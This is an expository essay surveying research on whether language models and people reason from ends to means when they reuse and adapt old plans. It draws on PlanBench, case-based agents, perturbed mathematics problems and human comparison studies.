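A score on a test like this also depends on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. Suppose a model did badly with a plain harness but well with one that helped it keep track of a long game. Its low score would reflect trouble keeping track, not only an inability to compose a solution. GPT-4's results with the renamed blocks raise the same problem of interpretation. The high score would not prove that the model composed each solution, since it might have learned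 general ways of exploring such games from similar ones in its training.

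## Can a language model adapt a plan to a case it does not fit?

Tests with renamed blocks show how much a language model depends on familiar wording, but they leave the model to find its own plan. A more direct way to study adaptation is to give the model an old plan, change the circumstances, and see what it does. Some changes affect a plan much more than others, as the airport traveller's case shows. A fast bus replaces her train, while a slow one also makes her change how she checks in. If the airline cancels her flight, she should drop the plan altogether.

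### Old plans in PlanBench

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) built *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests for language models. One of its eight tasks tests plan reuse. The prompt shows a Blocksworld problem with its solution, then a new problem with the same starting arrangement. The opening steps of the old plan solve the new problem, so the model only has to copy them and stop once the new goal is reached.

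*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example. The blue block starts on the orange one, and the old plan reverses them by unstacking blue from orange, putting blue down, picking up orange and stacking it on blue. The new goal is for the hand to hold the blue block while the other blocks stand clear on the table, which the first step of the old plan achieves. GPT-3's answer began by unstacking the blue block from the red one, although blue had never been on red.

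Another PlanBench task tests replanning. In the prompt, a plan runs until the hand is holding a block, but then the block ends up on another block and the hand is empty. The model has to reach the original goal from that state. Suppose the plan was "pick up A, stack A on C", and after the first step A ends up on D. The remaining step fails because the hand is empty, but adding "unstack A from D" before it repairs the plan.

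PlanBench accepts any plan that works, so a model can pass either test by ignoring the old plan and building a new one.

GPT-4 solved 65.3% of the reuse problems, 48.1% of the replanning problems and 34.3% of ordinary problems, where it also saw one solved example. The old plan may have helped, but the replanning problems may also have been easier because they start partway through a plan, when some of the work may already be done.

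Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, compared newer models on a small sample of PlanBench problems. The models alternated between reasoning and acting, and got feedback as they went. These are the percentages they solved:

| Model | Ordinary planning | Replanning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.0 | 34.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0 | 50.9 |
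| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 90.9 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 93.6 | 81.8 |

GPT-4o, like GPT-4, did better at replanning, but the stronger models did worse. The failed plan may have interfered, or the models may have failed to track the moved block's position. Given a written critique and a chance to try again, DeepSeek-R1 reached 98.2% on replanning and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 80.0%.

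Newer models are better at ordinary planning. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of problems on average across four PlanBench problem sets, two of them disguised. A model this good at planning probably gains little from an old plan on problems of this size, so its score on the reuse task would be weak evidence about whether it can adapt one.

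Smaller models still have trouble with replanning. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, gave Qwen3-14B, a small open model, 80 new replanning problems with five or six blocks. It solved one when it had to answer at once and 30 when it could write out its working first. Salas then trained the model on 24 valid plans it had produced this way, teaching it to give such plans without writing out the working. After this training, it solved 57 of the 80. Eight repetitions of the training gave scores between 45 and 70.

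The test problems did not match the training problems even when the blocks were renamed, so the model was not reproducing a stored plan. It had apparently learned a routine from plans it had first worked out at length, much as a physics student, with practice, comes to follow a familiar procedure instead of searching for a solution. Salas claims only that the training made one narrow skill reliable.

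*REPOT* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes its solution as a program and, if it fails, repairs it from a saved checkpoint instead of starting again. On 378 PlanBench problems, this beat the same method without repair for GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all with reasoning switched off. But the experiment had no comparison in which the model simply tried again, so some of the gain may come from having a second chance.

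### Agents that keep a library of past plans

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, often with other software. Some agents also keep a library of past work. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) describes the usual cycle: retrieve a similar case, reuse it, revise the result and store it for next time. CHEF did much the same with recipes. The main difference is that in these agents the language model does the adapting. The agent adds the old case to the prompt, and the model writes a new answer.

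To find a similar case, many agents convert each problem description into a list of numbers called an embedding. They compare the embedding E(q) of the new problem with the embedding E(P) of each old one by calculating

sim(q, P) = E(q) · E(P) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(P)‖)

The result is highest when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, which usually means the descriptions have similar meanings. This calculation takes no account of what the steps of the old plan require. PRIAR, by contrast, estimated how many parts of each old plan would break in the new situation.

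*A Case-based Reasoning Approach to Dynamic Few-Shot Prompting for Code Generation* (Dannenhauer, Dannenhauer and colleagues, 2024) describes an early agent of this kind. Its library held 41 cases, each with a user's request, a plan in words and working Python code. For a new request, the agent retrieved the three most similar cases and gave them to GPT-4 as examples for writing the new code. On 30 test requests, GPT-4 failed nine times with no examples, seven times with three fixed examples chosen at random, and six times with retrieved examples. Most of the gain therefore came from having examples at all, since retrieving similar ones prevented only one more failure.

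The kinds of failure also changed. Without examples, four of the nine failures came from doing steps in the wrong order, and with examples none did. But in four of the six failures with retrieved examples, GPT-4 wrongly assumed what form another function's output would take, a mistake it made only once without examples. GPT-4 may have copied steps along with assumptions that held only in the old case, as CHEF did with the extra egg white.

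A more recent system, PRIM, stores questions and answers instead of plans. Yin and Leake's 2026 workshop paper, *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse*, tests it on school-level multiple-choice questions in history, science and mathematics. Each case contains a question, the model's answer, whether the answer was right and, if it was wrong, the model's explanation of its mistake. For each new question, PRIM retrieves the case whose question has the most similar embedding, and the model determines how to use it.

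Yin and Leake compared six models with and without this memory. Phi-4 improved the most, from 78.8% to 90.9% in mathematics. GPT-4.1 nano improved in all three subjects, Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed, and GPT-3.5 Turbo got slightly worse in science. Only four of the 18 differences were statistically significant.

Past cases can also mislead a model. In one version of PRIM, the model tried a question again if its first answer was wrong, and PRIM stored the case only if the model eventually succeeded. With this memory, GPT-4.1 nano correctly answered 23 history questions that it had missed without it. But its total rose by only 11, so it must have missed 12 questions that it had answered correctly without the memory. Yin and Leake suggest that the longer cases may contain distracting information.

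In *Learning from Physical Experience* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot with and without a record of its earlier actions. The record included what the model had observed, what it had done, what each action was meant to achieve, and what happened. On tasks that required fine manipulation, the model succeeded in eight of nine attempts with the record and in none of nine without it. It stood a fallen bottle upright in two of three attempts with the record and in none of three without it.

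Those notes hold some of the information that PRIAR kept in its causal links. The experiment did not separate their effect from that of the rest of the record, so we can't tell how much they helped. The robot might have done as well with just a list of what had failed.

Agents also differ in how much of the adapting they leave to the model. Memory Transfer Planning retrieves and adapts code that has worked before, but according to *Learning and Transferring Closed-Loop Robot Software* (2026), it stores only the code for the high-level plan, not the code that carries out individual movements. *Enhancing HTN planning with large language models and case-based retrieval* (2025) describes a system that stores formal descriptions of planning problems. It retrieves an old description or has a language model write one, and a conventional planner then finds the plan. The system produced plans for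 more than 87% of 425 tasks, but the planner did the means-end reasoning, as NONLIN did when PRIAR's plans had gaps.

Whatever the method of adapting, it helps to start with the right case, and choosing a case because its description is similar can lead to the wrong one. *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity* (2025) gives a Blocksworld example with Google's Gemini. When the prompt contained a solved problem that looked like the new one, the model put one block on another and then tried to pick up the block underneath. When the example was instead a problem with a similar solution, the model produced a correct plan that began with the same four steps as the example.

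Beginners in Ross's experiments made the same mistake when they chose a method because two texts had similar subjects. Matching by solution is difficult because the new problem has not been solved yet. An agent would first have to draft a rough plan, as ML-CBP does before searching its library, so choosing a good case may already require some means-end reasoning.

### Cases, rules and procedures learned in training

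Most of what a language model knows about plans comes from its training. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated which training documents most influenced two models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematics problems. The most influential documents for the factual questions often contained the answer. Those for the mathematics problems usually did not, but many showed how to solve problems of that type, for instance with a formula or code. A document that influenced the answer to one problem also tended to influence the answers to others that required the same method.

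This suggests that the models had stored something more general than a list of answers. If they store plans in a similar way, retrieval may mean recalling a method and applying it to a new problem, as the students did when they used the garden method to find the size of a marching band. But Ruis and colleagues studied simple mathematics, not planning, and they estimated the influence of documents instead of retraining the models without them.

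Yi Hu and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024). They trained models on arithmetic but left out a block of neighbouring problems, such as sums in which both numbers fell within certain ranges. A model that had learned the rule for addition should be able to do the missing sums, but the models did badly on them, especially those furthest from any sum in the training set. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models relied on similar cases. But when they trained models on sums of up to five digits to write out an explicit rule and follow it step by step, the models could add numbers of up to 12 digits with more than 95% accuracy.

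However, a language model may also solve problems with a collection of partial rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with many small components that each respond to a simple pattern, such as the answer falling within a certain range. No component adds the numbers, but together they usually favour the right answer. The models therefore neither looked up a stored sum nor followed a single general procedure. Partial rules like these can work on many new problems and still fail without warning on one that looks ordinary.

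Planning experiments leave the same uncertainty. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), a small model trained on Blocksworld and package delivery solved 99.2% of new problems of the same kinds. It is unclear from that score alone whether the model learned the rules for what each action requires, because the new problems were much like the old ones and a model that relied on similar cases could also do well.

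However, language models can sometimes write a general rule for planning. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025), models wrote Python programs meant to solve every problem in a planning domain. The researchers inspected the programs that passed all their tests and found that GPT-4o's programs for 12 domains, and DeepSeek-R1's for 14, would solve every solvable problem the researchers' problem generators could produce. This doesn't show that the models follow such a rule when they write a plan themselves.

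### When a familiar method stops working

To test whether a model misapplies a method it has learned, researchers make a small change to a familiar problem so that the usual solution no longer works. An early example is *DS-1000* (2022), a set of programming problems. The score of Codex, an early model for writing code, fell by 3.4% when only the wording changed and by 9.0% when the solution had to change too.

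Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, did this more systematically with 279 difficult problems from American school mathematics competitions. They wrote two new versions of each. In one, the old method still worked. In the other, a small change to the wording meant that it did not. These are the percentages that four of their 18 models solved:

| Model | Original problem | Old method still works | Old method fails |
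|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

Scores fell sharply on problems where the old method failed, but these problems were also harder, so a model that never relied on memory would probably do worse on them too. To find out how often relying on the old method caused errors, Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by each of two models, on problems whose easier versions the model had solved. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memory.

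In one of their problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the chance that the three are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and ten of these give three consecutive seats, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12.

In the changed version, the three people present in a particular order. The first presenter must be sitting next to the second, and the second next to the third, so the three must still be neighbours, but with the second presenter in the middle. Two of the six possible seating orders meet this condition, so the answer is 1/12 × 2/6 = 1/36. In the response that Huang and colleagues print, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that the three people must be neighbours, then gave the old answer, 1/12, though it reached the right answer in 10 of 20 attempts.

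The model can also keep an old goal instead of an old method. Another original problem asks for every whole number that satisfies an equation. The changed version alters the equation slightly and asks for only the smallest solution. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation but gave both 10 and 13, as if the question still asked for every solution. This is an unusually clear failure of means-end reasoning, because the model reasoned correctly toward the wrong goal.

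When the old method no longer worked, showing the large commercial models the original problem and its solution corrected 24% to 40% of their earlier errors, but it also caused new errors equal in number to 18% to 40% of the earlier ones. For most models, the net improvement was less than five percentage points. The worked solution sometimes gave the model useful information and sometimes led it to miss the change, much as practice with Luchins's water jars led people to miss a simpler solution.

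This is a problem for agents that search their libraries by embedding. When Huang and colleagues searched with each changed problem, the original problem nearly always ranked first, even when its method no longer worked. Such an agent would therefore tend to retrieve the example most likely to mislead it.

All the models in this experiment date from early 2025 or before. Newer models may make these mistakes less often, but Huang and colleagues expected such mistakes to be a larger share of the errors that remain in stronger models, because stronger models make fewer calculation errors.

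### Can models substitute, repair and give up a plan?

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to the traveller's situation in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*. They took complete travel itineraries, cancelled a flight, closed an attraction or made a hotel unavailable, and had several programs revise the trip. One program uses a language model to edit the itinerary directly by adding, replacing or deleting items. Another, IPyHOPPER, repairs plans without a language model. A third uses a language model only to interpret the traveller's request, then has a solver build a whole new itinerary.

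A valid new itinerary existed in 375 cases with a single disruption. By editing, Gemini 3.8 Flash found one in 84% of these cases, DeepSeek V4 Flash in 85% and Qwen 3.8 Flash in 73%. IPyHOPPER found one in 96%. Almost every successful edit changed only one item and kept about 92% of the itinerary. The program that planned from scratch changed six to seven items on average and kept 65%.

This is good evidence that language models can do substitution, including finding a replacement that fits the budget, the schedule and the traveller's preferences, as the task required. IPyHOPPER's results also show that replacing one item was enough in at least 96% of these cases, so the models mostly failed because they did not find a suitable replacement.

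A substitution can succeed without this kind of checking. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), plans rehearsed on one simulated robot worked on a different physical robot after an adapter changed details such as the coordinates and gripper settings. The order of the steps and the role of each object stayed the same, so the adapter did not need to represent what any step was for, just as renaming the blocks in a tower plan requires no new planning.

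The evidence that models repair a plan by considering a step's purpose is weaker. The travel test hardly required this, since the models could usually find the equivalent of the fast bus and did not have to rethink how to check in a suitcase. Reasoning models repair most of PlanBench's interrupted plans, but they may do it by planning again from the new situation.

Finding the step to change can be harder than changing it. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) describes a planner that rewrites only the faulty part of a plan and keeps the text before and after it. If τ<sub>pre</sub> and τ<sub>post</sub> are the parts it keeps and ρ is the new part, the repaired plan is

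τ′ = τ<sub>pre</sub> ‖ ρ ‖ τ<sub>post</sub>

where ‖ means joining the parts together. The planner does not choose which part to rewrite. A separate component does that, and a failure may show up at a different step from the one that needs repair. The traveller might discover her problem at a closed bag desk, when the step she needed to change was packing a case too big to carry on board.

A better test would give a model two plans that contain the same step for different reasons, then remove one of the reasons. CHEF's strawberry soufflé has extra egg white because of the fruit, while another recipe might use it to make a larger soufflé. Asked to adapt both recipes to chocolate, a model that understood the purpose of each step would remove the extra egg white from the first and keep it in the second. A model that copied the old recipes would keep it in both and get the first wrong.

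Models are best at noticing that a plan must be dropped when the conflict is explicit. Yuan and colleagues included 125 trips that could not be saved because a required hotel was unavailable. When editing, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash recognised every one, but Qwen 3.8 Flash recognised only 48%. The models were told which hotel was unavailable, so the test measures whether they can recognise a stated conflict, not whether they can prove that a trip is impossible.

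Nobody told the models that the old method would fail on the altered mathematics problems. They had to notice this from a few changed words, and some used the old method anyway. Noticing that a plan will fail and then changing it is harder than changing it after being told.

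## If people also reuse plans, should the verdict on language models change?

A language model that applies a familiar method to an altered problem makes much the same mistake as the people who kept using a practised method on Luchins's water jars. If people get credit for means-end reasoning despite such habits, it seems unfair to deny it to models because of them. This parity argument has three steps:

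1. People mostly plan by adapting remembered solutions.
2. We credit people with means-end reasoning anyway.
3. So the fact that a language model mostly adapts remembered solutions cannot by itself show that it does no means-end reasoning.

The conclusion is modest. It removes one objection to crediting models and leaves open whether they reason, since they may lack something else.

The second step is ambiguous, because we might credit people with reasoning either because they reason while adapting a plan or because they can reason on other occasions. Someone reciting a phone number can reason but isn't reasoning at that moment. If we credit people for what they do while adapting a plan, we should also credit a model that adapts plans in the same way. If we credit them for what they can do on other occasions, a critic has to show that models can't do the same.

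Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, come close to making the parity argument. They object that critics treat a language model's uneven results as evidence that it only matches patterns, but assume that people reason from abstract models of the world. They suggest that pattern matching is "neither shallow nor a fallback mechanism", and that both people and language models rely on it heavily.

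In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Kambhampati's group applied a stricter standard, that reasoning "should be robust to name change". They therefore attributed GPT-4's occasional successes to pattern matching. People don't fully meet that standard either, since they took far longer to solve the Tower of Hanoi in its hardest disguises.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) gives a different reason for not judging people and language models alike. On reading about smoke, "humans infer real fire in the world, while LLMs predict 'fire' within sentences". If that is right, it counts equally against a model that works out a plan and one that recalls it, so it doesn't support the argument from retrieval.

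### How well do people do on Blocksworld?

Kambhampati's group gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, picked at random from the 600 they had used to test models. The participants got the same rules as the models and one solved example. Thirty-nine (78%) found a working plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although nobody had asked for the shortest. GPT-4, also shown one example, solved 206 of the 600 problems (34%).

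People therefore did much better than the best model of 2023. But more than a fifth of them failed on a problem with at most five blocks, and a year later o1-preview solved nearly all of the same 600 problems. With only 50 participants, people's true success rate could be from about 65% to 87%.

People and GPT-4 also worked under different conditions. An earlier version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* explains that people first wrote out a plan in their own words, then rebuilt it by choosing from a list of possible actions, and earned a bonus if it worked. Rebuilding the plan let them review it, while GPT-4 wrote a single answer. However, GPT-4 hardly improved, solving 214 problems, when the researchers had it write down the arrangement of the blocks before and after every step. A lack of space to work through the problem therefore probably does not explain the gap.

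The 78% score doesn't show how people found their plans. Few can have had a stored plan for those particular coloured blocks, but all had piled things up before. Testing people on the disguised problems would be more informative, but the paper's main results on those problems cover only models. If people had still scored 78% when "pick up" became "attack", they would have shown an ability that GPT-4 lacked, while a steep fall would have made them look more like GPT-4.

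### Familiar content helps people and models

The best like-for-like comparisons of people and language models come from logic problems. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) kept the logical form of a problem fixed and changed what it was about. A later revision added human participants, who answered newly written problems with the same instructions as the models. In one group, 625 people each got one question from each of three tasks. Another 360 were offered a bonus for getting the hardest task right.

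In one task, participants judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. Told that all students read and that some people who read also write essays, many people accept that some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept that some students are professors when the second premise is that some people who read are professors. Both arguments are invalid and have the same form, but only the first has a believable conclusion. People and all five models tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. Individual problems that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models.

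The hardest task was the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is D and 7, because only those could reveal a D without a 3, but people often choose 3 instead of 7. Many more people choose correctly when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The answer in that version is beer and 16.

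This puzzle takes a little means-end reasoning, since the solver has to pick the actions that would expose a false rule. The drinking version is the same problem with a familiar story, much as Blocksworld is Mystery Blocksworld with familiar words. In the experiment, people did barely better than chance overall. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than people, and they also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones.

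People and models made some different mistakes. People more often picked the two cards that the rule mentions, while models more often picked a card it does not mention, such as F. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the shared effect of content. The models may have copied human errors from their training text, or people and models may each have found that believable conclusions are usually true. If the models copied the errors, the similarity is weaker evidence that they think as people do.

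Studdiford and Lupyan found a similar pattern in predictions about everyday events. They tested 142 people and 46 models on short scenarios, and people chose the more likely completion 71% of the time. Most people could say that soup on a stove gets warmer when someone turns the stove on, but people often answered wrongly when the soup was on the table, where it gets colder. Turning on a stove is a familiar way to heat soup, and they overlooked that the soup has to be on it. A traveller makes the same kind of mistake if she relies on her usual train without checking that it is running.

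Another 70 people tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same questions a second time, so the errors were not just lapses of attention. The researchers also altered the activity of individual units inside language models. Units that responded to specific content, such as whether the scene involved a painting or a city, did more to make the models' answers resemble people's than units that tracked abstract structure.

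However, the model that most closely matched people was a small one that scored only 61%. DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) resembled people less. So the evidence that people and models share weaknesses is strongest for models that are no longer the best. Neither study tested multi-step plans, and researchers cannot alter units in a human brain in this way to see whether the same explanation holds there.

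### What makes a comparison fair?

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone can do in principle, from performance, which is what she does on a given test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they apparently expect objects to fall and merely have poor control of their hands.

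Firestone recommends making comparisons between people and machines fairer by giving machines human limitations, giving people the machine's limitations, or letting each take the version of the test that suits it. In one experiment, people had to label patterns of visual noise using only the labels available to an image-recognition program. They agreed with the program's seemingly absurd answers more often than chance.

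Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns against "anthropofabulation", his word for measuring other minds against an exaggerated picture of our own. He also distrusts critics who say a machine lacks "real" or "genuine" learning, because they can tighten the meaning of those words whenever a machine passes a test. Defining real planning as working everything out without help from memory sets a standard that skilled people rarely meet.

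Some tests have been unfair to models. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, discuss a study in which people beat language models at complicated grammar. The people had received training and feedback, but the models had not. When another researcher added a few examples to the models' instructions, the models did as well as people or better. Kambhampati's group did try to be fair to models on Blocksworld. GPT-4 solved 210 problems written in ordinary English but only 106 written in a formal planning language, and Valmeekam and colleagues in that group say they reported the English results because they were higher.

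Tests can be unfair to people too. Gemini 3.1 Pro could write tens of thousands of words of working before it answered, so a person given the same problem should have paper and several hours. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), the disguised problems use labels such as "pred7" and "act3" in a formal planning language, and the instructions do not mention the renaming. Most people can't read that language, so a fair human version would put the rules into English and keep the meaningless labels.

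Researchers should also judge failures by people and by models according to the same standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the question of why people's errors should count as slips while a model's errors count as signs of missing ability. If limited working memory excuses people who struggle with a disguised version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, then trouble keeping track of odd names might excuse a model.

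That excuse has limits. Firestone describes Nim, a chimpanzee who was taught sign language because chimpanzees cannot produce human speech. Nim still did not learn its grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that he lacked the ability. GPT-4 received similar help with Mystery Blocksworld, but it solved only 10% of the problems when given a key to the disguise and 9% when it wrote out each step's effects. In another experiment, a validator reported the errors in its plan up to 15 times. GPT-4 then corrected 41 of 50 ordinary problems that it had failed at first, but only five of 50 Mystery ones. Its weakness with the disguise therefore looks more like a missing ability than an accident of the test. Newer models' results do not support the same conclusion about them.

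### Four proposed differences

A critic can accept that people reuse plans and still argue that they do something with them that models don't.

The fire commanders worked out a plan when nothing they remembered fitted, and some of Novick and Holyoak's students solved the marching-band problem without the method they had learned. GPT-4 mostly could not work out plans for disguised problems, but reasoning models can, to varying degrees. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview solved 94% of 200 problems in a domain with more possible moves than Blocksworld, and 52% of the disguised versions. By 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was solving disguised problems in domains it had not identified about as often as a leading planning program.

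People and language models now differ by degree in their ability to find a means without an old plan, and the difference depends on which model and which person one compares. This ability is relevant to means-end reasoning, but having it doesn't show whether a planner used means-end reasoning when an old plan worked.

Checking a recalled plan by imagining it bears directly on means-end reasoning. Kambhampati's group gave each of 48 people a plan suggested by GPT-4 for a Blocksworld problem, and only three accepted a wrong suggestion. If the suggestions were right about as often as GPT-4's plans in general, about 30 were wrong, so most people who received a bad plan must have noticed. In related work, the group found that language models were no better at checking plans than at making them.

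But people do not always check their plans. Commanders often acted at once, and the experiments with syllogisms show that a believable conclusion can make people approve a bad argument. Models also vary in how well they check. A reasoning model can write out the consequences of each step, but o1-preview still failed to recognise most impossible Blocksworld problems, and it is unclear whether the strongest models of 2026 can reliably tell that a plan will fail. The difference between people and models may still be large, but no finding so far shows that it is a difference in kind.

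People sometimes reuse plans they made themselves. A traveller who compared trains with taxis years ago did her own means-end reasoning, even if she now only reuses the result. A language model learned most of what it knows from other people's writing, but people also get plans from colleagues, cookbooks and teachers. Reasoning models also learn partly from their own attempts, because their training rewards answers that turn out to be correct. Salas's small model learned a planning routine from plans it had produced itself.

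Who made a plan affects who deserves credit for the original reasoning, but has less to do with whether someone reusing it is reasoning. The plan's maker may find it easier to adapt, since she is more likely to know why each step is there, unless she has forgotten.

By definition, means-end reasoning requires the reasoner to have the end that the plan serves. The traveller wants to be at the airport, but a language model receives a goal in its instructions, and philosophers disagree about whether it can want or intend anything.

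People also receive goals from others, so this does not separate them from models. The participants in the Blocksworld experiment had no interest in where the blocks ended up until the researchers gave them the task. They then took on the goal, perhaps for the bonus. The critic has to argue that a model cannot take on a goal in this way.

A weaker requirement, which experiments can test, is that the goal should guide what the planner does. Kambhampati's group rechecked GPT-4's Blocksworld plans under very lenient rules, which treated every action as possible and ignored anything an action would undo. About 39% of the plans still missed the goal. Under those rules, a plan can fail only if it lacks a step for at least one part of the goal, so the goal was not guiding GPT-4 reliably. Newer models keep to the goal much more often, as their scores show.

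Language models may differ in kind from people in whether they have ends in the full sense, and a better test score would not settle that question. But this difference would also apply to a model that built every plan from scratch. A critic who relies on it is making an argument about what models are, which no longer depends on retrieval.

### Three possible conclusions

One response is to credit both people and models with means-end reasoning when they reuse plans. This fits how we ordinarily talk about people, and it avoids having to distinguish remembering from thinking. But it counts too many things as reasoning. A traveller who waits for a train she knows is cancelled is reusing a plan, and so is Block's machine when it looks up a reply. Millière and Rathkopf exclude a lookup table because it cannot handle new cases, and they require a general and flexible strategy instead. With a condition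 like that, reusing a plan is no longer enough to count as means-end reasoning.

Another response is to say that neither people nor language models use means-end reasoning for most of what they do. This is consistent and keeps the claim that retrieval isn't reasoning, but it makes our view of people less plausible. The fire commander's choice of the ladder belt wouldn't count as reasoning because he remembered it, even though he chose it because he thought it would work. With practice, people would also stop counting as reasoners at the things they do best. A strict version of this view would rule out planning from scratch as well, since that also relies on memory.

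The remaining option is to judge each episode by what the planner did to the plan. A planner, human or model, reasons from end to means at the point where it works out that a step would fail and finds another way to meet the same need, but not when it copies the plan or swaps one name for another. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly calls for testing models by evaluating their process, because memorising text can also produce right answers. However, it defines memorisation narrowly, as near-exact copying that usually fails when the wording changes more than slightly, so most adapted plans fall outside the definition.

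Judging by episode also helps with systems that have several parts. Kambhampati's group gave GPT-4's Blocksworld plans to LPG, a planning program that starts from a faulty plan and repairs it. LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average, compared with 15.8 when it started from an empty plan. About half of each original plan survived. The group compared this to case-based planning, with GPT-4 supplying the old case and LPG adapting it. On this approach, credit for the repairs goes to LPG, and GPT-4's contribution must be assessed separately.

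If the verdict depends on how a planner reached its plan, there is no longer a single verdict on people or on language models. Each verdict also requires evidence about that process, which is hard to get for either. Buckner describes experiments in which people chose between options and then, after a distraction, received one they had not chosen. Most of them readily explained why they had picked it. A model's written reasoning can also leave out or misstate what influenced its answer.
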